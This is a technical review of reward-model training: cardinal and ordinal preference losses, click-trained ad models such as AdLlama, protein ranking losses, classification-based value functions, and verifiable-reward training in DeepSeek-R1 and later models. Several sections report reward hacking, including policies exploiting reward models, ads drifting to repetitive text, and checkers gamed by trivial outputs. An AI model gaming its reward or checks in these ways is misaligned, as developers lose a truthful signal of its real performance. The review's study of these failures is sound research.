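Whitfill and Slocum asked raters for amounts of money instead of grades. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, has more than 25,000 judgments of response pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

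Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, picked the better of two responses and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. For some of the data, they valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of naming a price. The raters reported that stating an amount made each judgment take only 6% to 10% longer.

The raters never actually paid the amounts they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum cite findings from experimental economics that stated and real payments usually differ little. A rater who exaggerates every amount by the same factor causes no problem, because the researchers can divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. But exaggerating some kinds of improvement more than others would distort the trade-offs that the amounts are supposed to determine. The raters also agreed with one another only about 67% of the time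 on a small shared set, and each training example had a single rater.

To train on the amounts, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the Bradley-Terry loss in DPO with squared error. Write $\hat r$ for the reward that DPO assigns to a response, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If a rater would pay $w$ to replace response $y$ with $y'$, the loss is

$$\big(\hat r(x,y')-\hat r(x,y)-w\big)^2$$

This method is called cardinal DPO, or CDPO. On held-out pairs, its implied reward differences predicted the stated amounts with 56% less squared error than those of ordinary DPO. That suggests the amounts aren't pure noise, though CDPO had an advantage because it was trained to predict them.

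Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley-Terry model, because the distribution of amounts has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. This argument doesn't work, because the distribution reflects both errors in judgment and true differences that vary from pair to pair, and the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the errors.

### Three tests of CardinalPrefs

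The first experiment tested whether the main problem raised by the theorem occurs with human raters. It used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a rater could say which model they preferred overall. Raters also compared and priced the responses to each prompt. Each training method then set a single weight for mixing the two models, and Whitfill and Slocum counted the method as correct if it put more weight on the model the rater preferred.

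When there is only one weight to adjust and each model gives one fixed response per prompt, DPO favours the model that wins more prompts, and CDPO favours the one whose wins have the higher total dollar value. The experiment therefore tests whether total dollar value predicts people's overall choices better than the number of wins does.

Over 401 trials, CDPO favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 trials, of which CDPO got 44 right and DPO 16. The total exceeds 48 because both methods are correct if the rater has no preference between the models. This is the best evidence in the paper that amounts of money contain useful information beyond the order. It also suggests that the problem is fairly uncommon in this setting, as counting wins gave the right answer in five cases out of six. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded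 this one because its results looked promising, so CDPO's true advantage may be smaller.

The second experiment trained a real language model, Mistral-7B, on simulated judgments. A reward model replaced the human rater and scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset. DPO trained only on which response had the higher reward, while CDPO trained on the exact difference. CDPO ended with a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and its reward after 2,000 training steps was already higher than DPO's after 14,000.

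These conditions favour CDPO about as much as possible. Its labels had no errors, and the same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results. DPO's labels had no errors either, but this removed the noise from which a Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a difference. The experiment shows how much it could help to know the exact size of each difference, which real raters can't supply.

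The third experiment used the human amounts in place of simulated ones, with these results:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern is what Whitfill and Slocum predicted. CDPO lost some accuracy on style and gained some on pairs raters cared about more. But both methods ranked barely half of the pairs correctly, which is close to chance. The results also varied widely with the drift penalty $\beta$. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%. At 0.25, both ranked only 34% correctly, well below chance, which suggests that the training or evaluation was unstable.

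The paper describes the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, but on 500 prompts that is about 30 wins against 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both policies were also much weaker than Wang and colleagues' starting model, which won more than half of its comparisons on the same benchmark.

CDPO changes both the labels and the loss, so these experiments can't separate their effects. A useful control would be DPO with each pair weighted by the stated strength of preference, much like Wang and colleagues' scaled loss. If it did as well as CDPO, the benefit would come from asking people how strongly they prefer a response, and squared error would not be needed.

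### Learning what the grades mean

The margin and scaled losses count "much better" as three times "slightly better" only because the grades are numbered 3 and 1. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let the model learn the spacing between grades using ordinal regression, an established statistical method for ordered categories with no known distances between them.

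The reward gap $\Delta$ between two responses is a point on a line, and cut-offs divide the line into grades. The chance that a rater's grade lies above a cut-off $c$ is $\sigma(\Delta-c)$. Suppose the cut-offs for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the gap is 2. The chance of "much better" is $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%. The chance of at least "better" is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%, which leaves 35% for "better" itself. Training adjusts the cut-offs and the rewards together to make the raters' actual grades as probable as possible.

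Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets with graded comparisons, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. In the most favourable case, Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, learned cut-offs scored 84.3% on RewardBench, against 80.2% for the margin loss. They won in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset. Their average over all six was 78.5%, against 76.8% for the scaled loss and 75.4% for the margin loss.

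It also learned something about the size of preferences, predicting the grade on held-out pairs to within one step 72.5% of the time. Scaled and soft-label models did so less than 50% of the time, using cut-offs fitted to their margins after training. Shifting every training grade by one step left RewardBench scores between 81% and 85%, because the cut-offs moved to compensate.

The result on the severity of errors is less convincing. When plain Bradley-Terry ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the two rewards differed by 3.8 points on average, compared with 0.5 for learned cut-offs. But dividing all of a model's rewards by ten would shrink these differences by 90% without changing any ranking. The comparison needs a common scale, especially because training with learned cut-offs includes a penalty that keeps the cut-offs small.

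All the baselines were variants of Bradley-Terry. Nobody has yet shown that learned cut-offs beat squared error on ratings of the same responses.

### Scores from 1 to 9

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a reward model to output a probability for every grade from 1 to 9 for each response. If the model gives A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives B a 100% chance of a 6, the predicted chance that A beats B is 60%. Training on ordinary comparisons raises the predicted chance of the raters' verdicts.

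Replacing this loss with Bradley-Terry on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points, depending on the benchmark. The comparison isolates the effect of the loss, but part of the training data came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 annotated, so the judgments were not all human.

The method can also use labels that call a response good, normal or bad, by pushing its score towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3. The benefit depended on label quality. With rough labels, mostly from an AI, the average over the newer benchmarks rose by only 0.3 to 1.0 points. On role-playing conversations, the technique raised the score from 68.1 to 70.2, compared with 67.9 for Bradley-Terry with a margin. As in HelpSteer2-Preference, judgments of individual responses added information that comparisons lacked.

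### Training on ratings and comparisons together

Wang and colleagues trained on ratings first and comparisons second, while Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train on both at once in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. Their network has two output layers on a shared body. They train one layer on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss to produce a single reward, and the other with squared error to predict ratings of several qualities. Both losses update the shared body, so each kind of label can improve the other layer's scores.

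The headline result is that a joint model with 7 billion parameters scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 88.8 for a regression model with 70 billion. Both learned from the HelpSteer2 ratings, but the smaller model also trained on 40,000 comparisons and started from a different language model. Comparisons at equal size are more informative, and they show gains in both directions:

| Output layer tested | Starting model | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
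|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Mistral, 7 billion | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Ratings | Gemma, 2 billion | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Comparisons | Gemma, 2 billion | 64.2 | 71.0 |

The joint models still had more training data than either model trained alone, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this in one experiment by keeping only the rated responses that also appeared in the comparison data, so the ratings added new labels but no new text.

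That experiment used the reward models to train policies on prompts from a different source and graded the responses with a separate, larger reward model. The joint model's policy improved more than those of the alternatives. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models worked less well. It helped in reinforcement learning, but when used to pick the best of many responses, the average did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone because the ratings model was weak.

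When the prompts came from the same source as the training data, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model showed the usual signs of reward hacking, with its own scores rising steadily while the larger model's scores rose and then fell. With the joint model, both sets of scores kept rising. The ratings may have helped because a policy that must score well on several qualities has fewer easy ways to exploit the reward model. But the larger model was also trained on preference data, so its scores would not have revealed exploitation of any bias it shared with the smaller models.

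## Reward models trained on measured numbers

The experiments on ratings and comparisons all fitted opinions, and a helpfulness rating of 3 has no exact meaning. A click rate or a protein's binding strength is a real quantity. Several teams that had such numbers got better results by converting them into rankings or classes, even though squared error seems the obvious way to learn them. Only some of their reasons for converting the numbers are arguments against regression itself.

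### Learning from clicks on Facebook ads

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained to rewrite advertisers' text. An advertiser types a message, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run.

Meta had trained its earlier model to imitate ads rewritten by contractors or by a larger language model. To improve on it, the team needed a reward for text that people click on. They took the data from an older Meta tool that let advertisers test several human-written texts for the same ad. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, paired texts from the same ad, and treated the one with the higher click rate as preferred.

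This gave about 7 million pairs, on which the team trained a reward model with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. They then used reinforcement learning against that reward model to train the imitation model into AdLlama. The data are therefore measured outcomes, but the reward model is trained to rank them.

Jiang and colleagues also tried regression, training a network to predict each text's click rate. This network was worse at predicting which of two similar texts would do better, and the researchers consider the order of the texts more important than the rate itself.

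### Why the rest of the ad has to match

An ad's click rate depends not only on its text but also on its picture, who sees it and what it sells. Suppose two texts for a restaurant get click rates of 5.5% and 5.0%, and two texts for a house sale get 1.1% and 1.0%. A network that learned only to recognise restaurant ads could predict 5.25% for the first two and 1.05% for the others. These predictions would account for more than 99% of the variation in click rates but would not show which text in each pair got more clicks.

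Pairing removes this problem. The two texts in each of Meta's pairs ran with the same image, title and targeting criteria, so the effect of these on the click rate is the same for both. If the texts had run with different pictures, a reward model could have learned to favor a dull text because its picture attracted clicks.

But a developer can pair texts without discarding the numbers. Whitfill and Slocum fitted reward differences to amounts of money, and the same method would work with the difference between two click rates, or the logarithm of their ratio. On the logarithmic scale, both improvements above equal 0.095, because both are 10% gains. Jiang and colleagues compared regression on separate texts with ranking of matched pairs, so they changed both the pairing and the training objective. They don't report trying regression on matched differences, so their result is good evidence for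 pairing but weak evidence for ranking.

Another way to account for the rest of the ad is to include it in the reward model's input. *Interactor* (2026), a system that writes descriptions for search ads, uses a reward model that takes in the user, the ad and the description, and predicts whether that user will click. On test data, the model scored a view that led to a click higher than one that didn't more than 70% of the time, and its average predicted click rate was 4% above the true one. That is accurate enough to forecast traffic, but it doesn't show that the model can rank two descriptions for the same ad, because much of the accuracy could come from predicting which users click a lot.

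Meta's pairs are also an imperfect experiment. The older tool automatically shifted views towards the texts that were doing well, so the two texts in a pair may have reached somewhat different people. A text with an unlucky start may also have received too few further views to recover. Showing every version to users with equal probability would avoid both problems.

### How noisy a click rate is

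Jiang and colleagues argue that a click rate is less noisy than a label from a few raters, because thousands of people contribute to it. But each person adds very little information, since about 97% of them don't click on anything.

Suppose text A has a true click rate of 3.3% and text B has 3.0%. After 2,000 views of each, we expect 66 clicks on A and 60 on B, but chance alone typically moves each count by about eight. If $n$ is the number of views per text, the probability that A has the higher measured rate is roughly

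$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{p_A-p_B}{\sqrt{\big(p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big)/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Views of each text | Expected clicks, A and B | A measures higher | Two such tests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16.5 and 15 | 61% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 66 and 60 | 71% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 330 and 300 | 89% | 80% |
| 50,000 | 1,650 and 1,500 | 99.7% | 99% |

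At Meta's minimum of 2,000 views, repeating the test would therefore give the same winner only 59% of the time, whereas Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. The two tasks are very different, and many of Meta's ads had far more than 2,000 views, but measured outcomes clearly contain noise too.

The noise also affects how to read the reward model's accuracy. On pairs it hadn't seen, the model picked the text with the higher click rate about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If 71% of the recorded winners were truly better, even a perfect model would match the record only 71% of the time. A model that matched it 57% of the time would be picking the truly better text in about 67% of pairs, provided its mistakes were unrelated to the errors in the record. The actual share of correct labels is unknown because it depends on how many views each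 text got and the true gap in click rate within each pair.

Noise causes a subtler problem for the Bradley-Terry loss, which estimates the size of a difference from how often one side wins. When texts like A and B have 2,000 views each, A wins 71% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.9. With 50,000 views each, A wins 99.7% of the time and the gap is 5.7. Text A is 10% better in both cases, so the learned gap depends partly on how many views the texts got. Squared error on the measured differences wouldn't have this fault, since extra views make the measured difference more precise without changing its average. The critics have a good point here, because Meta knew the size of each difference and then trained on data from which that size is hard to recover.

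*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes product titles for an online shopping platform run by Alibaba. A model trained on products with at most 100 page views ranked 52.3% of reliable test pairs correctly. This rose to 54.9% when the training products had 101 to 500 views, and to 57.6% when they had more than 500.

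They then gave each pair a weight proportional to its gain in click rate, and halved the weight unless the same title also won in a second, identical test. The finished system raised the click rate by 1.11% over human-written titles. It also used a new way of generating candidate titles, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the weights. Weighting by gain also has a drawback, because the largest measured gains tend to be partly luck.

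### The ten-week trial

Jiang and colleagues tested AdLlama in a randomised trial of 34,849 advertisers in the United States from 16 February to 25 April 2024. They assigned each advertiser to either AdLlama or the imitation model from which they had trained it. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations during the trial.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (p = 0.03), roughly an increase from 3.1% to 3.3%. This estimate adjusts for each advertiser's earlier click rate, industry, budget and other characteristics. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 13%. When the team divided all clicks by all views, the rate was 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% in the comparison group, a relative increase of 13%. Both analyses favour AdLlama, but the size of the improvement remains quite uncertain.

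Better text may not explain the whole increase in click rate. Advertisers with AdLlama created 19.9 variations on average, compared with 16.8 in the other group, although they did not create more ads. Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing versions more often, so having more versions to choose from could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better. The extra variations are still a good sign, because advertisers were apparently more willing to use AdLlama's suggestions.

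The trial is strong evidence that reinforcement learning on clicks can beat imitation in a real product. It didn't compare clicks with human raters' opinions as training data, or ranking with regression as a way to fit a reward model to clicks, so it doesn't show which is better in either case.

### What the click rate left out

Reinforcement learning reliably raised the reward model's score, but after a certain number of steps the text became irrelevant or repetitive. The policy also tended to write longer and longer ads, so the team subtracted a penalty for each token (a unit of text). These are familiar signs of reward hacking. Measuring outcomes didn't prevent them, because the click rates came only from texts that people had written.

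The team chose which saved version of the model to use by monitoring training with a second reward model, fitted to different data, and by having people compare a small number of outputs. The human comparisons were still needed because the second reward model might not reveal a weakness shared by all click data.

Clicks are also a stand-in for purchases, which are usually what advertisers want. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that purchases are too rare to give a usable signal. Suppose one click in 50 leads to a sale. Then 2,000 views of an ad produce about 1.2 sales, and a text that sells 10% more would come out ahead only 53% of the time, counting ties as half. Using clicks reduces random noise but may introduce a systematic error, since some phrases may attract curious people who never buy.

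A reward closer to sales doesn't remove the need for other checks. *RELATE* (2026), another system for writing ads, added a reward based on conversions, meaning actions such as purchases that follow a click. The business metrics improved significantly, but the diversity of the texts and their scores for meaning fell. Adding rewards for diversity and meaning partly reversed these declines, but conversions then rose more slowly.

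### Proteins and distorted scales

Protein engineers measure how well some variants of a protein work, such as how strongly each binds to a target, and train a network to predict which untested variants will do better. Brookes, Otwinowski and Sinai (2023), in *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis*, compared squared error with the Bradley-Terry loss on such data. For the Bradley-Terry loss, they paired variants and labeled the one with the higher measurement as the winner.

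They expected ranking to work better because the scale of a measurement can be distorted. In their model, each variant $x$ has a simple underlying score $f(x)$, but the laboratory measures

$$y=g(f(x))$$

where $g$ is a function that always increases but may be sharply curved. Biologists call this global epistasis. It can come from the physics of the protein or from the instrument, for example when many weak variants fall below the level that the instrument can detect.

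Suppose two mutations each add 1 to the underlying score, and $g$ is the exponential function. The original protein measures 1, each single mutant 2.7 and the double mutant 7.4. Adding up the separate effects predicts only 4.4 for the double mutant, so a regression model also has to learn an interaction of 3.0. With ten such mutations, it has to learn 1,023 effects and interactions to reproduce ten effects on the underlying score. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the order of the measurements, which $g$ doesn't change, so a network can fit the comparisons with those ten effects alone.

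In simulations, Brookes and colleagues trained networks on 256 of the 1,024 variants of an artificial protein. As they made the distortion stronger, networks trained with squared error became worse at ranking all the variants, while networks trained with the Bradley-Terry loss often stayed nearly perfect. When trained on every variant, the Bradley-Terry networks recovered the underlying scores almost exactly, apart from their zero point and unit. Error-free comparisons show only which variant scores higher, not by how much, so the simplicity of the underlying function presumably supplied the missing information. Brookes and colleagues have no theory of when this will work.

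On real measurements from FLIP, a benchmark with 15 tasks, the Bradley-Terry loss had the higher average rank correlation with the truth on 14 tasks. The table shows the correlations for five of these tasks, along with the share of the best 10% of variants that each method identified.

| Task | Rank correlation, squared error | Rank correlation, Bradley-Terry | Top 10% found, squared error | Top 10% found, Bradley-Terry |
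|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding protein, train on up to 3 mutations | 0.81 | 0.88 | 54% | 66% |
| Binding protein, random split | 0.93 | 0.95 | 82% | 82% |
| Virus shell, train on 1 mutation | 0.34 | 0.49 | 5% | 14% |
| Virus shell, train on up to 2 mutations | 0.75 | 0.80 | 49% | 46% |
| Heat stability, human cell proteins | 0.49 | 0.57 | 32% | 36% |

Brookes and colleagues' claim that the Bradley-Terry loss never did worse than squared error holds only for rank correlation. Squared error found more of the top variants on four of the 15 tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on two of those. Engineers usually want to find the best variants. The Bradley-Terry loss also treats a tiny difference between two measurements like a large one, even though noise could easily have reversed the tiny one. Most of the simulations had no noise, and Brookes and colleagues note that they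 didn't study the complex noise of real laboratory data in detail.

Later work partly supports ranking. Roberts, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Low-N Protein Activity Optimization with FolDE*, simulated a laboratory that can test only 16 mutants in each of three rounds. A neural network trained with a ranking loss found many more of the top 10% of mutants than one trained with a regression loss. But it found only slightly more than a random forest, an older method that averages many decision trees and is commonly used for regression in protein engineering. The apparent weakness of regression may therefore come largely from how neural networks learn from a few dozen numbers.

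In that study, the ranking loss also let Roberts and colleagues train the network first on scores from a protein language model and then on laboratory measurements in different units. They didn't have to convert one scale into the other because only the order mattered.

Some theory also supports ranking for searches of this kind. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) gives conditions under which ranking has the better error guarantee, for example when the best designs are hard to separate from slightly worse ones. This is because squared error uses much of a network's capacity to get the values of bad designs right, which doesn't help find a good one. However, a better guarantee doesn't always mean a better result. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) points out that many successful recommender systems are trained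 with squared error and still rank items well.

These results apply best when someone wants the top item from a list, and less well when a policy has to make tradeoffs between prompts. If the measured scale itself matters, as with sales in dollars, a ranking loss removes useful information along with any distortion.

### Keeping the numbers but dropping squared error

A developer can also keep the sizes of measured numbers and fit them with a different loss. The best evidence comes from value functions, networks that predict partway through a task how much reward is still to come. A reward model grades a finished response instead, but it also outputs a single number. Developers have traditionally trained value functions with squared error.

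*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) replaces squared error with HL-Gauss, which divides the range of possible values into bins, treats each bin as a class, and spreads each target number over nearby bins in the shape of a bell curve. Suppose the values run from 0 to 10, in ten bins of width 1, and the correct value is 3.5. With the paper's usual setting, the bin from 3 to 4 gets 50%, the bins on either side get 23% each, and the next two get 2% each. The network learns to output these percentages by minimising cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Averaging the bin centres, weighted by the percentages, turns the output back into 3.5.

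Classification brought large gains over squared error, including about 30% on Atari games with one type of large network, 40% on the word game Wordle and 67% on simulated robot tasks. How the classes were made mattered, since a simpler scheme that splits each target between the two nearest bins did worse than squared error on Atari.

Unlike ranking, HL-Gauss preserves the size of the target. The title *Stop Regressing* is slightly misleading, because the network still predicts a number. These experiments are evidence against training with squared error, but they give no reason to discard measured sizes.

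How far HL-Gauss's advantage over squared error extends to reward models depends on its cause. Farebrother and colleagues' Atari games normally repeat the previous action a quarter of the time instead of using the one the player chose. With this randomness switched off, the two losses performed about equally well. Most of the advantage also disappeared when the network had to predict the results of a fixed policy instead of one that kept changing. A reward model trained on old click data has fixed targets, so it would not get that part of the benefit. Its targets are very noisy, though, and when the team added noise to the rewards, HL-Gauss's performance fell less than squared error's.

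*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why a low squared error can be a poor guide to good decisions. Suppose a network is wrong by 0.5 in one situation out of 100 and exactly right in the rest. Its average absolute error is 0.005, while the square root of its average squared error is 0.05. The absolute error limits how much reward bad choices can lose, so the squared-error figure makes the network look ten times worse than it needs to.

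Ayoub and colleagues prove that a model can learn much faster with cross-entropy than with squared error when the best choice succeeds almost every time. Their guarantee offers no such advantage for ads, where only a few percent of viewers click on even the best text. Their experiments covered only one task, balancing a pendulum.

Switching the loss can also do harm. Tarasov, Brilliantov and Kharlapenko (2024), in *Is Value Functions Estimation with Classification Plug-and-play for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, switched it in three algorithms that learn from recorded data. On a set of simulated movement tasks, one algorithm's average score fell only from 81.2 to 80.6, but the other two algorithms' scores fell from 74.1 to 61.6 and from 74.9 to 57.8. Tuning the new settings reversed much of the drop. On harder maze tasks, one algorithm's success rate fell from about 74% to almost zero,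 and tuning didn't help.

Results in language models are more favourable so far. *Start Classifying* (2026) reports experiments in which the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a value function predicts the chance of success while the policy is still writing. Predicting exactly this chance minimises the expected squared error. But in practice, the network trained with squared error became overconfident about answers that were likely to fail, which distorted the signal to the policy.

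Switching to HL-Gauss, with everything else unchanged, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five sets of competition maths problems from 15.9% to 18.7%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts from 38% to 48%. A plain yes-or-no classification loss also raised that share, to 46%, but slightly lowered average accuracy, to 15.5%. The benefit therefore seems to come from spreading each target over neighbouring values, not simply from treating success and failure as classes.

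## Reinforcement learning on automatically checked outcomes

In those maths experiments, a program compared each final answer with a known one and awarded 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It fully adopts one half of the critics' proposal, because the reward depends on whether a response works and not on anyone's opinion of it. It doesn't need the other half, regression, because the program's check replaces the reward model that regression would fit.

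*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends automatic checks wherever a task allows them. A program gives the same response the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, and developers can work out exactly what it rewards.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the method widely known. It describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One of them, R1-Zero, learned from automatic checks alone, in a loop of four steps:

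1. The policy writes 16 responses to the same question.
2. A program scores them. On a maths problem, the policy must put its final answer in a marked place, where the program compares it with the known answer. On a programming problem, the program runs the code on test cases. A separate reward with equal weight checks that the policy put its reasoning between the required tags.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with the average of the 16.
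4. It makes responses above the average more likely and responses below it less likely.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way for 10,400 rounds, with 32 questions in each. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek used no reward model for maths, programming or logic because its researchers had seen policies hack reward models during large-scale training. Retraining a reward model to counter this would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

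But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For R1, DeepSeek kept the automatic checks on reasoning tasks and added two reward models for general prompts. One was trained to score helpfulness, using a pairwise loss on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair four times with the order shuffled. The other reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses individually labeled "safe" or "unsafe". DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that more training on preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking.

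DeepSeek also measured the share of R1's words that were in the right language and rewarded the model for it. This reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer text they can read. DeepSeek therefore still relied on human preferences to choose what to measure.

### From pass or fail to a training signal

R1's training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_{16}$ of a group into training signals by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation:

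$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response gets a signal of 0.75/0.43, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, or −0.58. A positive signal makes every token in the response more likely, including any mistaken steps before the correct answer.

| Correct responses out of 16 | Signal for each correct response | Signal for each wrong response |
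|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | none | none |

One clear advantage of pass-or-fail labels over comparisons is that two wrong answers both get 0, whereas a rater who has to choose between them will mark one as better.

The signals still don't reflect how much a prompt matters. Their absolute values in a group add up to 16 when half the responses are correct, but only 7.7 when a single one is. Training therefore has the strongest effect on questions of medium difficulty, and a question about a drug dose counts no more than an equally hard riddle. Whitfill and Slocum's criticism of comparisons applies here too.

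Most automatic checks also don't record how much better one response to a prompt is than another. When Nvidia trained the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) on competitive programming, a program earned 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise, so failing one test out of 100 earned the same score as failing all of them. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which covers models that carry out tasks with software tools, converts even its graded scores to 0 or 1.

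This is usually deliberate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that many developers use binary rewards to make checkers harder to hack. If the correct answer in 90 of 100 tests is "no", a program that always prints "no" would get a partial score of 0.9 without solving anything. Developers who use binary rewards for this reason measure the size of the difference but discard it, much as Meta did with its click rates.

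### What laboratories combined in 2026

Reports from 2026 mostly describe the same division of labour as R1. The exception is the specialised case of *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which used only automatic checks because every prompt in its training set had a correct answer that a program could recognise. Mellum2's developers also wanted to avoid a reward model whose noise might dominate the training signal.

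General-purpose models also need rewards for prompts whose outcomes can't be checked automatically. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rewards from rules, trained reward models that output a score, and generative reward models, which are language models that write out an evaluation. Rules are precise but cover little. The trained reward models that output a score give steadier signals than the generative ones but are easier to hack.

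In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), published in April, Nvidia trained the model on automatic checks first, then used RLHF in a separate stage. It trained the Nemotron 3.5 models, from October, on both at once, scoring each response with the program or reward model that suited its prompt. Nvidia then trained several specialist models, including one for chat that learned mainly through RLHF, and had Nemotron 3.5 Super imitate them. The chat specialist supplied 20% of the prompts in the first round of imitation and 30% in the second.

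*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) moved furthest from classic RLHF. DeepSeek kept rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, but stopped using reward models that output only a number. On other tasks, the policy judges responses against written criteria, and training improves both its judgments and its answers. According to the report, this needs only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek therefore replaced most of its human labels, largely with a model's judgments rather than measured outcomes.

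### Rewards for speed and accuracy

Some checks produce more than a pass or fail. For instance, a developer can time a program once it has passed its tests, but then has to choose a scale for the reward. Rewarding seconds saved would make a 10% improvement to a ten-hour job worth 3,600 times as much as a 10% improvement to a ten-second job. Rewarding the logarithm of the speed-up makes equal percentage improvements worth the same, so going from 8 seconds to 4 is worth as much as going from 4 to 2. Neither scale is right in general, because the value of a faster program depends on how often people run it.

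Nvidia used a graded reward to train Nemotron 3.5 Super's video specialist to track objects. The reward depended on how accurately the model located the object in each frame and whether it detected when the object was hidden.

GRPO can discard much of the information about how large the differences in reward are. Because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, a group of programs whose speeds differ by 1% can produce training signals as large as a group whose speeds differ tenfold. In forecasting, this division can train a policy to misreport its own uncertainty.

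### Scoring forecasts after the event

A forecast such as "70% chance of rain" can be scored once the day is over, even though it is neither right nor wrong on its own. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

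Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%:

| Stated probability | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast has the best average. If the true probability is $q$, the average score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the squared term is smallest when $p=q$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Squaring is essential because exaggerating would improve the score if it were the absolute difference between $p$ and $y$. With $q$ at 70%, a forecast of 70% would average 0.42, while a forecast of 100% would average 0.30, which is better because lower scores are better.

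This is the strongest case for the critics' preferred method. A single outcome is a very noisy measurement of a probability because it is always 0 or 1, but squared error still leads to the right probability on average. The reward also keeps its size, so a confident mistake is penalized much more than a cautious one.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the negative Brier score to train a model with 14 billion parameters. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and gave the model news headlines from before each forecast date. They then added 100,000 automatically generated questions. They tested the model on 1,265 later questions.

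| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from how often the events happen. Training closed about two-fifths of the Brier score gap between the small model and the market, and the model overtook o1, which is much larger. Combining seven forecasts may explain part of the gain, though a version trained on only the first 10,000 questions reached a Brier score of 0.199 without combining forecasts.

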